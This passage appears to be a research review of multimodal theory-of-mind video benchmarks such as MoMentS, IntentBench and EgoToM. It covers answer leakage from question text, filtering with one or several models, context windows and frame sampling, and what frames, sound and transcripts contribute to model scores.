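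Training the language model first can reveal a bias that an ordinary question-only test misses. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark selected to require images, and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates and have very regular answers. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

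Questions written by hand probably have fewer such patterns than templates, but Social-IQ shows that they can still have strong ones. The procedure would take little computing time on MoMentS, since Brown and colleagues needed only 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. All the questions about a film should stay in the same part, because one question can reveal the answer to another. The sticky-notes question, for example, may reveal the answer to the one about the journey.

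### What did the IntentBench audit find?

IntentBench is a 2025 test of social understanding by the developers of HumanOmniV2, a multimodal model. Of its 2,689 questions, 2,356 come from Social-IQ 2.0. The developers knew that some of these were easy to guess, so they identified them by giving GPT-4o the text alone, and replaced some of the wrong answer options. In *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026) checked whether this had worked.

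Four small language models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered the 2,356 multiple-choice questions without the videos. A question counted as answerable from text alone if all four models chose the right option. If the models had guessed at random among four options, all four would have been right on about one question in 256. They were all right on 616 questions, or 26.1%.

When de Vries and colleagues restored the original options, the share fell to 24.4%, so the new distractors had made the test slightly easier to guess. The developers had taken these distractors from the right answers to other questions about the same video, much as in one version of DeSIQ. They often didn't fit the new question, so a language model could rule them out.

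GPT-4o seems to have been good at finding the easy questions, but the new distractors didn't make them harder. Among the 1,264 questions with at least one new distractor, the four models agreed on the right answer to 39.2% with the original options and 42.4% with the new ones. Among the other 1,092 questions, they agreed on the right answer to only 80, or 7%.

The replacements had the opposite effect on models that received the videos, lowering accuracy on the 1,264 changed questions from 84.7% to 74.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 88.1% to 75.9% for HumanOmniV2. De Vries and colleagues think this is because the new distractors are true of the video. A model that recognises several options as true still has to work out which one answers the question. The replacements were meant to reward models for using the video, but they did not make the answers any harder to guess from text.

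De Vries and colleagues also found 192 questions faulty enough to remove. In 57 of these, the developers had replaced at least one distractor, sometimes with an option identical to the right answer. Most of the faults came from Social-IQ 2.0 itself, where the official answers include "this is a test" and "I do not speak Spanish". The auditors ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked and read down the list until they had seen 300 in a row without a fault. They read more than half of the questions this way, so a few faulty ones may remain.

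Removing both groups, which overlap by 18 questions, leaves a hard split of 1,899 questions. On this split, Qwen2.5-Omni's question-only accuracy was 46.9%, down from 55.1% on the full benchmark. Random guessing would score about 28%, because the questions that don't come from Social-IQ have different numbers of options. Training the same model on similar questions, still without video, raised its score to 62.0%.

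Removing the questions that could be answered from the text alone was sensible, because it made the score depend more on the video. Picture and sound added 9.9 points to Qwen2.5-Omni's score before the removal and 16.3 points afterwards. The published totals also imply that the model got about 93% of the removed questions right from the text alone, but only about 82% with picture and sound.

Still, 46.9% is well above 28%. A question stays in the hard split if even one of the four models misses it. De Vries and colleagues considered removing questions that three of the four got right, but decided against it because this would shrink the benchmark and discard some questions that multimodal models find difficult. If the models guessed at random, that rule would remove about 5% of four-option questions. That seems an acceptable loss for a split meant to require the video, though the actual loss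 would be larger.

### One model, several models or entropy?

If one model decides which questions are too easy, the finished test may be hard mainly for that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four text benchmarks, including one on everyday social situations. They used each model in turn as the filter, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

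Stronger filter models generally lowered every model's score, so the remaining questions were harder. But the filter model's own score usually dropped most. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model being tested, the tested model never rose in the ranking. All but the weakest models fell several places, and those were already at the bottom.

GPT-4o probably has a similar disadvantage on MoMentS. The check removed questions on which GPT-4o's first guess was right, so its guesses should be wrong unusually often on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the filters in the 2021 study had all the information needed to answer, while GPT-4o guessed without the film. Still, a ranking that put GPT-4o just below another company's model would be hard to trust.

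This matters less for the question-only accuracies on MoMentS, since none of the four models was used as the filter. They also did much worse than on the pilot, which suggests that other models largely use the same clues GPT-4o relied on. Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. IntentBench appears to have been both filtered and measured with GPT-4o, which would have exaggerated the improvement.

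Phang and colleagues also found that filtering disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators had disagreed, much as the filter for R³-VQA's human-written questions probably kept more of the debatable ones. This is a particular concern for MoMentS, where question writers can pass the check by making a distractor almost as good as the right answer. Adding more filter models wouldn't solve the problem, because Phang and colleagues found the same effect with every filter model they used.

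A panel of models makes the filter less dependent on any one model. The IntentBench audit gives some evidence of this. Granite-4.1-8B, a text-only IBM model that was not on the panel, scored 41.5% on the hard split, but the published totals imply that it got about 92% of the text-answerable questions right. The panel had evidently found questions that are easy for other models too. However, if the vote must be unanimous, each added model makes agreement rarer, so a larger panel removes fewer questions. Setting a limit on the models' average hit rate would avoid this.

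Another approach is to measure how uncertain a model is, instead of counting its right answers. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AffToM*, a video test about emotions, have a language model assign a probability pₒ to each option o without the video. They then calculate the normalised entropy of the four probabilities:

S = −(1 / log 4) · Σ pₒ log pₒ

The entropy score is 1 if the model gives every option 25%, and 0 if it gives one option 100%. If it gives one option 60% and divides the rest equally, the score is 0.80, and at 90% the score falls to 0.31. The probabilities show a moderate preference directly, whereas six trials can miss it by chance. Entropy also detects a strong preference for a wrong option, which the MoMentS check does not.

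An entropy rule can count against useful questions. For example, a question about a lie can be useful because a model without the film confidently chooses the wrong answer, but the rule would penalize the question for that confidence.

The rule in AffToM is also looser than it appears from the formula. Hu and colleagues give entropy a weight of 0.3 and a quality score a weight of 0.7, and accept a question if the total is at least 0.8. A question with a perfect quality score therefore needs an entropy of only 0.33, so it would pass even if the model gave the right answer a probability of 88% and each distractor 4%. Further automatic filtering and human review removed more than half of the 4,174 candidate questions, and may have removed many such cases.

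Using entropy doesn't solve the problem of relying on one model either. Hu and colleagues appear to have used one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, both to write the questions and to calculate the probabilities. A benchmark team could average the probabilities from several unrelated models, with the options in several orders, and reject a question only if the average clearly favours the right answer. That would keep the questions in which the obvious answer is wrong.

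## How much of the film should the model see?

Every MoMentS question comes with two context windows, both ending at tⱼ, the moment the question is about. The full window, [t₀, tⱼ], begins at the start of the film, and the focused window, [tᵢ, tⱼ], begins at the start of the immediate context. For the question about the woman's journey, tᵢ is 5:51 and tⱼ is 6:01, so the focused window lasts 10 seconds and the full window just over six minutes. On average, focused windows last 42 seconds and full windows 388 seconds. The standard deviation of the focused windows is 55 seconds, more than their mean, so most are probably shorter than average and a few are much longer.

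The choice of tᵢ already helps the model, because someone who knew the answer picked the relevant scene. With the full window, the model must determine how far back to look.

### Why stop at the moment asked about?

Ending the window at tⱼ means that Villa-Cueva and colleagues don't need to put hints about timing in their questions. It also prevents hindsight. In an example from AffToM, a wife sees a fabricated medical report and wrongly concludes that her husband is infertile. He realises that she feels wronged. Later he sees her find the real report and infers that she now feels disbelief and guilt. A model given the whole video may answer "disbelief and guilt" when asked about the first moment.

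Hu and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions about the time before and after such an event. When models got only one question in a pair right, it was more often the "after" question. They also classified two models' wrong answers and found that the most common error on "before" questions was using information from later in the video.

A model tested on MoMentS can't make this mistake, because it never sees what happens next. It can still confuse what the audience knows with what a character knows, for instance if an earlier scene showed something that happened while the character was out of the room.

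### Scores with each window

The first three numeric columns show accuracy when models received 64 frames and the transcript. The last column shows how the score changed with the full window when models had only the transcript. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores where available.

| Model | Focused window | Full window | Change | Change, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 52.0% | 49.4% | −2.6 | +1.4 |
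| InternVL 2.5 8B | 51.8% | 46.6% | −5.2 | +0.6 |
| LongVA 7B | 44.5% | 44.2% | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 44.3% | 38.0% | −6.3 | +2.9 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 67.7% | 66.0% | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| InternVL 2.5 78B | 61.5% | 61.1% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 56.2% | 53.4% | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 43.1% | 41.0% | −2.2 | −0.8 |

When given frames, all eight models did worse on the full window, by 2.7 points on average. The smallest drops could be due to chance. LongVA, built for long visual inputs, and the large version of InternVL lost almost nothing.

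Villa-Cueva and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty open models have with long videos. The last column suggests a more specific explanation, because the drop appears only when the models also have to use frames. Without frames, six of the eight models did slightly better with the full window. Most of these gains are too small to mean much individually, but the longer text evidently did not hurt the models.

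Longer sound recordings also lowered scores. Kimi-Audio, which receives no picture, fell from 48.6% with the focused window to 31.7% with the full one. Four other models scored 35% to 40% from the questions and options alone, so Kimi-Audio seems to have got very little out of six minutes of sound. Qwen2.5-Omni lost four points with only the sound, but gained a point with only the transcript.

Among the small models, accuracy on emotions and intentions was notably higher with the focused window. Knowledge, desires and non-literal communication did relatively well with the full window, and Villa-Cueva and colleagues suggest that background about the characters helps with these. This is plausible, since a man's anger is often visible in the moment, while whether he knows a secret may depend on a conversation five minutes earlier.

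But "relatively well" here means relative to the other abilities in the same window. Models didn't necessarily answer these questions better with the full window than with the focused one, since knowledge questions could move up the ranking just because emotion questions had dropped. Beliefs and percepts were the hardest abilities in both windows.

Another possible, simpler explanation for the drop on emotion questions is that the model no longer saw the face at the right moment. Scores likewise fell more on questions tagged as depending on body language than on those tagged for speech.

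### Where do the 64 frames go?

Since a model gets 64 evenly spaced frames whichever window it sees, the full window leaves far fewer of them for the scene the question is about. The number is roughly

n = 64 · (tⱼ − tᵢ) / (tⱼ − t₀)

For windows of average length, n is 64 × 42 / 388, or about 7. The other 57 frames show the earlier story. For the journey question, n is about 2, so a model with the full window might miss the one expression that reveals the lie. A model with the focused window gets 64 frames of the woman and the girl during those ten seconds.

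Switching to the full window therefore gives the model the earlier story but removes about nine tenths of its frames of the scene. A lower score could mean that the model handles long stories badly, or just that it can't see the scene properly.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested whether more frames would help by giving three small models 96 frames instead of 64 on 1,500 of the questions. With the full window, accuracy went from 47.7% to 47.3% for LLaVA-Video, from 45.5% to 42.6% for LongVA and from 45.6% to 48.2% for InternVL. With the focused window, one model gained 1.7 points and the other two lost about a point each. The researchers suspected that the extra frames were redundant or overloaded the models, and kept to 64.

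This makes it unlikely that 50% more frames would greatly improve these three models. It is much weaker evidence about whether lost detail caused the drop, because using 96 frames only reduces the spacing between frames in the average full window from 6 seconds to 4, and gives the scene 10 or 11 frames instead of 7. A model would need about 590 frames to match the focused window's spacing.

Small models may also be the wrong ones to test. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of frames from 0 to 64 on AffToM, smaller models levelled off after 16, while larger ones kept improving. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B also became less accurate as videos got longer. However, the models saw 64 frames of every video, so the longer videos again had wider gaps between frames, and they also had different questions.

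### EgoToM and first-person video

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of video more finely. This benchmark from Meta uses recordings from cameras that people wore while cooking, repairing things or working outdoors. Its 1,039 questions ask about the wearer's goal, belief or next actions. The wearer's face is usually out of view, so a model has to rely on what the person does.

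Human annotators had already written a timed narration of each recording. GPT-4-Turbo read the narration of a five-minute clip, chose a moment when the person started something new, and wrote the goal, belief and next actions that fitted what happened afterwards. It then wrote the wrong options using only the narration up to that moment. The correct answer is the one that the person's later behaviour supports, so the questions test the predictive half of theory of mind, which the MoMentS examples do not. The researchers checked the questions by hand, but the belief is still GPT-4-Turbo's interpretation.

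They also removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B could guess consistently without any context. Because of this filtering, GPT-4-Turbo later scored about 15% on goal questions without context, below the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options.

Every video window ends at the moment asked about, and the sampled frames always include the last one. The models got the last frame alone, the last 5 seconds, the last 30 seconds, or everything from the start of the clip, which is two and a half to four and a half minutes. In a separate condition, they got the written narration of the same stretch instead of frames. The scores below are for GPT-4-Turbo and are approximate, because *Video-Only ToM* read them off the original charts.

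| What the model received | Goals, frames | Goals, narration | Beliefs, frames | Beliefs, narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame, or last narrated action | 78% | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Last 5 seconds | 85% | 68% | 51% | 44% |
| Last 30 seconds | 87% | 82% | 53% | 48% |
| Everything so far | 83% | 85% | 45% | 47% |

More narration helped a lot with goals, and helped with beliefs up to 30 seconds. More video helped less, and the longest window was worse than 30 seconds for both goals and beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that this is partly because each model received a fixed number of frames. GPT-4-Turbo had 20, so the gap between frames grew from about 1.5 seconds in the 30-second window to around 10 seconds in the longest. MoMentS has the same confound, and in both cases text, which doesn't become sparser as the window grows, gave a different pattern from video.

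Lost detail can't be the only problem, though. VideoLLaMA2-72B answered about 54% of belief questions correctly from the last frame alone, but only 46% from eight frames spread across the clip. The eight included that same last frame, so the model had lost nothing, and the seven earlier frames seem to have lowered its accuracy. Li and colleagues tested only 70% of the questions, including around 230 about beliefs, so some of the eight-point difference may be due to chance. The model's accuracy on next actions also fell, from 47% to 40%.

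*Video-Only ToM* also tested newer models, but only with the longest window. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 51.3% on beliefs and 55.6% on next actions from 24 frames. The older models did better with only the last few seconds, but nobody appears to have checked whether Gemini 3 Flash Preview would too.

**People and short clips.** Li and colleagues also tested four colleagues who didn't know the project, on about 225 questions. Their scores hardly depended on the length of the video:

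| Video shown to people | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 seconds | 89% | 71% | 77% |
| Last 30 seconds | 88% | 72% | 78% |

The longer clip let people correct some answers, but it also led them to abandon others that were right. The researchers suggest it may have distracted them from the final moment. The last few frames sometimes showed the start of the next action, which would also make five seconds more informative than it should be.

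Film viewers may still need the earlier story, and no one in this test saw more than 30 seconds. Five seconds of someone kneading dough shows most of what matters about their goal, but five seconds of a woman talking about a journey doesn't show that she is ill. Even in EgoToM, some questions depend on earlier events. For example, someone who has already checked the oil in a lawn mower is unlikely to believe that it needs more, but a viewer who missed the check can't know that.

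### Choosing frames and remembering events

Sampling frames at even intervals is easy to implement but wasteful, because it gives a static shot as many frames per second as an argument. Villa-Cueva and colleagues recommend choosing frames that show faces, hands and shifts of gaze. In an early attempt at choosing frames, *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye* (2024) trained the model Video-ChatGPT to find the frame most relevant to a question from Social-IQ 2.0. The model's answers were nonsensical before training, but afterwards it found the right frame 69% of the time, or 78% with an improved training method.

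The best way to choose frames depends on the questions. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial understanding, compared consecutive frames from one part of a video with the same number spread over all of it. Three models did much better with the spread frames, because a short stretch missed key events. The MoMentS results show the opposite, probably because an annotator has already found the relevant stretch.

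A memory system is meant to provide both coverage and detail. *LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for questions about characters' emotions in videos averaging about 20 minutes. The system processes a video in order and writes a note on each event, recording who felt what, why, and which expressions or words support this. It also links events to earlier ones that help explain them. To answer a question, it retrieves the relevant chain of notes and looks again at the clips behind the most important ones.

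This system scored 60.2% on 558 questions about whole episodes. The next best, another memory system, scored 45.5%, and four models designed for long video scored between 8% and 22%. Replacing the event notes with descriptions of fixed-length stretches lowered the score to 51.6%. Keeping the notes but ignoring the links between events lowered it only to 57.6%, so most of the benefit seems to come from how the system divides and describes the video.

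Zhang and colleagues blame the long-video models' poor results on compression and dropped frames, which lose brief emotional cues, but they did not test this by varying the number of frames. The same models also did badly on scenes averaging 1.3 minutes, where the best of them scored 39.2%, compared with 64.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These models may be weak at recognising emotions, whatever the length of the video.

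In a smaller study, *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how strongly frames from three short cartoons conveyed the characters' mental states. They compared these ratings with ones people gave continuously using a joystick. In some conditions, the model also got four or five descriptions of earlier frames, spread over the previous 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds. It always saw the current frame, so any change in its rating came from the added context.

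Two of the three models generally agreed with people as well as before or better, especially with 8 to 12 seconds of context, while the third hardly changed. The one marked exception was a model whose ratings for one cartoon moved away from the human ratings with 4 seconds of context, apparently because it used the descriptions to read mental states into an ambiguous early scene. Sixteen seconds is far too short to show what a whole story contributes. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), by contrast, includes questions that draw on entire feature films.

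### Separating the story from the detail

MoMentS already contains nearly everything needed for a better comparison, because each question has both tᵢ and tⱼ. An experimenter could vary the frames of the scene and the frames of the earlier film separately. For windows of average length, there would be four conditions:

| | Scene only | Scene and earlier film |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed scene** | 64 frames (the existing focused window) | 64 frames of the scene and 57 of the earlier film |
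| **Sparse scene** | 7 frames | 7 frames of the scene and 57 of the earlier film (the existing full window) |

The earlier dialogue would accompany the earlier frames. Comparing the columns would show the effect of adding the story while holding the scene constant, and comparing the rows would show the effect of detail. The exact numbers would vary by question, following the formula for n. Each frame should also be labeled with its time in the film, because the frames in the top right condition are unevenly spaced.

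If a model did better in the top right condition than in the top left, the earlier story would be helping it, and its lower score with the existing full window would be due to the sparse scene. If it did worse, the story might be distracting it, as the earlier frames seemed to distract VideoLLaMA2. A fifth condition could test whether any extra input distracts the model, by replacing the earlier part of the film with the same amount of an unrelated film, labelled as unrelated. A model that uses the story should do better with the earlier part of the same film than with the unrelated one.

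The comparison also needs human viewers. Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested people only with the full window, and they say future work should look at how its length affects human performance. One group could watch only the focused window and another the film from the start, with nobody seeing the same film both ways. If the first group did almost as well as the second, most of the questions could be answered from the scene alone, and models would have little to gain from the earlier story. If the first group did much worse, the earlier story would matter, and a gain of about one point from six minutes of dialogue would mean that models were using that dialogue poorly.

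## Do models use the pictures and sound, or mainly the words?

Researchers usually investigate this with an input ablation, which means running the same model on the same questions with and without one input and comparing the scores. Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested MoMentS with four combinations of inputs, always alongside the question and its options:

- the transcript
- the transcript and 64 video frames
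- the film's sound
- the sound and the frames

The three audiovisual models could take all four, the video models only the first two, and the speech models only the sound.

### What do the frames add?

With the focused window, adding frames to the transcript helped all nine models, by 6.1 points on average.

| Model | Transcript | Transcript and video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 45.6% | 52.0% | +6.4 |
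| InternVL 2.5 8B | 45.4% | 51.8% | +6.4 |
| LongVA 7B | 41.5% | 44.5% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.4% | 44.3% | +5.9 |
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 62.1% | 67.7% | +5.6 |
| InternVL 2.5 78B | 52.2% | 61.5% | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 45.8% | 56.2% | +10.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 38.4% | 43.1% | +4.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 8B | 47.1% | 50.2% | +3.1 |

Using a larger language model can raise scores more than adding frames does. Given only the transcript, LLaVA-Video 72B scored 16.5 points higher than the 7B version, while frames added only about 6 points to either version's score. Better guessing may explain some of the 16.5 points; nobody measured how accurately the large models answer when given only the question. InternVL gained more from frames, which added 9.3 points to the larger version's score, than from size, which added 6.8.

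With the full window, the average gain from frames dropped to 2.9 points, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.3 points lower with frames than without them. These results would be expected if only about seven frames show the scene in question.

The next table gives the average gain for each ability, again with the focused window. It covers the four small video models and the three audiovisual models.

| Ability | Frames added to transcript, video models | Frames added to transcript, audiovisual models | Frames added to sound, audiovisual models |
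|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +6.2 | +6.6 | +11.3 |
| Emotions | +6.4 | +5.5 | +11.5 |
| Desires | +4.4 | +5.2 | +11.9 |
| Beliefs | +4.5 | +6.0 | +15.0 |
| Intentions | +5.9 | +6.6 | +12.4 |
| Percepts | +4.4 | +7.9 | +6.3 |
| Non-literal communication | +4.8 | +4.1 | +8.4 |

The frames helped with every ability, but the gains in the first two columns are too similar to rank the abilities confidently. Villa-Cueva and colleagues say that non-literal communication gained the least and suggest that it depends more on dialogue, but it gained the least in only one column. In the other two, percepts had the smallest gain or tied for it, which is odd for questions about what a character can see or hear.

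The third column is also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. Its gains average about 11.5 points when weighted by the number of questions, but the same three models gained only 8.4 points overall when frames were added to sound. Questions with several tags count more than once in the average, though this seems unlikely to explain a three-point difference.

### Is sound better than a transcript?

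Sound should be at least as useful as a transcript because it also includes tone of voice, but the results for the audiovisual models were mixed.

| Model | Transcript | Sound | Transcript and video | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 45.8% | 48.5% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 38.4% | 34.2% | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 8B | 47.1% | 39.6% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

Only Qwen2.5-Omni did better with sound than with the transcript, and this advantage disappeared when it was also given frames. Of the two speech models, Kimi-Audio scored 48.6% and Qwen2-Audio scored 35.5%, which is about what other models score when given only the question and answer options.

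Even when a model hears the words correctly, it may ignore how the characters say them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, which tested whether six audio models recognised emotions from the words or from the voice. The models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral or absent, whatever the voice sounded like. They gained little when voice and words expressed the same emotion, and did badly when the two conflicted. A model like this would gain little from sound if it already had a good transcript. This is a serious weakness for questions about sarcasm, where tone may be the only sign that a compliment is meant as an insult.

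Newer models do use the soundtrack. When *SocialReasonBench* (2026) muted the videos in its test of social reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped by about 6%. The largest drops were on questions about emotions and the causes of social outcomes. But muting a video removes the words as well as the tone of voice, so the result doesn't show which the model had been using. Testing the muted videos with a transcript would help to separate the two.

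### How much of the score depends on the film?

Four models have a known question-only accuracy, so their scores can be broken down further. One of them, LLaVA-Video 7B, scored 40.1% with only the question and options, 45.6% with the transcript added, and 52.0% with the frames added too. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's final score is 27.0 points above chance. It got 15.1 of those points, or 56%, from the question and options alone.

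| Model | Random guessing | Question and options | Plus transcript | Plus video | Share of margin above chance available without the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 25% | 40.1% (+15.1) | 45.6% (+5.5) | 52.0% (+6.4) | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25% | 36.1% (+11.1) | 38.4% (+2.3) | 44.3% (+5.9) | 57% |
| LongVA 7B | 25% | 34.9% (+9.9) | 41.5% (+6.6) | 44.5% (+3.0) | 51% |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 25% | 36.3% (+11.3) | 45.4% (+9.1) | 51.8% (+6.4) | 42% |

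Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that models still rely mostly on text, which these figures support if "text" includes the question and answer options. The transcript added only 5.9 points on average and the frames another 5.4, so the film's dialogue helped these models hardly more than its pictures did.

The steps are not strictly additive, partly because the order matters when two inputs contain the same information. If a man shouts that he is furious, both the transcript and his face reveal his anger, but the whole gain is attributed to the transcript because it is added first. The human scores on MMToM-QA show how large this effect can be. Video added 10.5 points for people who already had the text, but video alone put people 18.9 points above chance. MoMentS has no condition with frames but no dialogue, so nobody can calculate its steps in the other order.

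The opposite happens when a question needs both inputs, as when a friendly sentence comes with a contemptuous look. Neither input is enough alone, so whichever is added second gets the credit. *OmniReasoning* (2026) tested for this with questions that require reasoning over video. It counted the questions a model got right from either the sound alone or the picture alone, then compared that total with the model's score when it had both. It concluded that the questions the model could answer from one input alone do not explain the benefit of having both.

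The gains are also net figures. LLaVA-Video's 6.4 points amount to about 150 more correct answers, but with the frames it could have corrected 250 answers and got 100 wrong that it had right without them. The 40.1% shows what the model can do without the film, but not how it answers the same questions with the film. A person might guess the white lie from the options and still check the woman's face when shown the scene.

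**When pictures matter more.** *PsycheMME* has the condition that MoMentS lacks. Its 1,000 questions about social interactions cover mental states, but also what people need and how to respond to them.

| Input | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Plus transcript | 67.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus pictures | 73.4% | 65.7% |
| Plus both | 76.5% | 69.7% |

Pictures raise Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.4 points without the transcript and 9.5 points with it, about three times as much as the transcript does.

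Much of this drop comes from one kind of question. The score is an average over eight abilities, one of which is matching speech, gaze and actions to the right people. Removing the video lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on that ability by 30.7 points, which accounts for 3.8 of the 9.5 points it lost overall. For MiniCPM-V4.5, the same ability accounts for 5.6 of the 9.6 points lost. A single image from the middle of the video, together with the transcript, gave both models more than half the benefit of the pictures. One image can show who is present and what they are doing, but not how an expression changes.

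Video quality matters too. *MOTOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify students' behaviour, thinking and emotions from classroom recordings. Removing the video lowered the average score of the paper's own system from 42.8 to 39.5 out of 100. The paper partly attributes this small drop to noisy, low-resolution recordings.

### How do transcript errors affect the comparison?

The transcript condition in MoMentS measures how well models do with a flawed transcript. On the 50 films with human transcripts, the word error rate was 20.6%, and 36.3% of the speaking time was missing or given to the wrong speaker. A newer version of the speech-recognition model had a lower word error rate, 16.6%, but it missed or misattributed 40.9% of the speaking time and failed to transcribe some films at all.

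A better transcript would probably raise the transcript-only scores and reduce the gain from video, because the frames currently make up for some of the transcript's errors. If the transcript attributes a confession to the wrong man, for example, a frame showing who is speaking may correct it. Even perfect speaker labels wouldn't fully solve this, because MoMentS questions describe characters by their appearance, and a label like "speaker 2" doesn't show which lines belong to the woman with the ponytail. Some of the gain from video may therefore come from identifying characters rather than reading their expressions.

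Some of the gain from video may come from subtitles. Adding frames raised the six video models' scores by an average of 5.6 points on the English films and 8.8 on the others, most of which have subtitles in the picture. Villa-Cueva and colleagues suggest that the subtitles may help models work out when each line is spoken. The subtitles may also give the models a better version of the dialogue. The ablation counts either benefit as a gain from video, even though a model that reads subtitles is using words.

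A useful check would be to replace the speaker labels in the 50 human transcripts with the descriptions used in the questions, then rerun the transcript condition on those films. If frames still improved the results, that would be better evidence that models use faces and gestures.

### Do stronger models use the picture better?

The MoMentS ablations used open models from 2024 and early 2025. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* later reported 70.7% for GPT-4o on the benchmark, but an overall score doesn't show how much the picture contributed.

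The best evidence on a stronger model comes from a similar test. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions about narrative clips of up to five minutes, with the sound alone and with both sound and picture.

| Type of multiple-choice question | Sound | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (visible facts) | 67.5% | 79.4% |
| Audio | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| Narrative | 69.0% | 65.7% |
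| Social | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| Scene presentation (such as visual composition) | 63.6% | 59.3% |

Adding the picture greatly raised the score on visible facts but lowered the other four. Liu and colleagues suggest that it distracts the model from the dialogue. The drop on social questions is only a dozen or so answers and could be chance, but it is still surprising that the picture didn't help. The drop on scene presentation is even more surprising, because questions about visual composition should require the picture. Perhaps the dialogue or the answer options reveal many of those answers.

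The clips also come with a test of whether models can match speech to speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had to transcribe each line, give its start and end times, and draw a box around the speaker's face. Its word error rate was 29.0%, and its times overlapped with the correct ones by 68.3%. Its face boxes overlapped with the correct ones by only 7.7%, compared with 3.5% when it had to guess without the picture. Some of the low overlap may come from badly drawn boxes around small faces rather than from choosing the wrong person. Still, a model that can't tell who is speaking will struggle to work out what each character knows.

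Qwen3-Omni transcribed speech less accurately when it was given video as well as sound. Its word error rate rose from 36.8% with sound alone to 75.8% with one video frame per second added. For this model at least, the picture seems to have made the dialogue harder to use.

### Can a caption replace the video?

De Vries and colleagues compared video with a written description of it. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Omni on the same social and emotion questions. The first copy received only the question and answer options, the second also received a caption, and the third received the video and sound instead of the caption. A separate model wrote the captions without access to the questions, so it could not select details that pointed to the answer. The scores below are for the hard split of IntentBench.

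| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 46.9% | 62.0% |
| Question, options and caption | 62.1% | 68.6% |
| Question, options, video and sound | 63.2% | 69.5% |

Training raised scores most when the model had no information about the video, so the advantage of having video and sound fell from 16.3 points to 7.5. On emotion questions, the score without any video doubled from 37.7% to 75.8%, evidently because the model had learned which emotions are usually correct.

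After training, the model answering the questions scored only 0.9 points higher with video and sound than with the caption, a difference of about 17 questions, so it gained almost nothing from receiving them directly. The picture could still have been useful, because the captioning model had used the video and sound to write its description.

One possible explanation is that the captions contain the information needed to answer the questions. People can describe most social situations in words, and a detailed caption might mention that a man looks away when his brother asks about money. The EgoToM results fit this explanation, since GPT-4-Turbo did about as well with the full written narration as with frames. However, GPT-4-Turbo had also written those questions from the narration, which biased the comparison in favor of text.

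The other explanation is that the model extracts little from video. The captioning model is also based on Qwen2.5-Omni, so it may miss the same glance or hesitation as the model answering the questions. The two would then get similar scores because they have the same weaknesses, even if the video contains much more than either picks up. De Vries and colleagues favour this explanation, though they acknowledge testing only one base model.

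The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, given the shared base model and other models' trouble matching speech to faces. Captions written by people would be a better test. If the model did much better with those captions than with the video, it would be missing things in the video that people notice and can put into words. If people also did better with the video than with the human captions, some of the evidence would be hard to put into words.

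### Can researchers make a model rely more on the picture?

*Video-Only ToM* presents VisionToM, a method that changes a model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an input) without retraining the model. It works on attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input influence each other.

1. The researchers take a video and make small changes to its pixels, chosen to push the model towards a wrong answer. For each attention head, they calculate the average difference between its activations for the original and altered videos. This gives a visual correction, δ_V.
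2. They keep the video the same and compare the activations for right and wrong answers. Small networks learn to move the wrong-answer activations towards the right-answer ones, which gives a reasoning correction, δ_T.
3. Simple classifiers identify the heads whose activations best separate the original videos from the altered ones, or the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. When the model answers a new question, the software adds the corrections to the outputs of those heads:

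new output = original output + α(δ_V + δ_T)

The number α sets the strength of the change. The researchers used 30% of the EgoToM questions to calculate the corrections and tested the method on the other 70%. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 61.5% → 74.5% | 38.9% → 45.3% | 24.0% → 29.7% |
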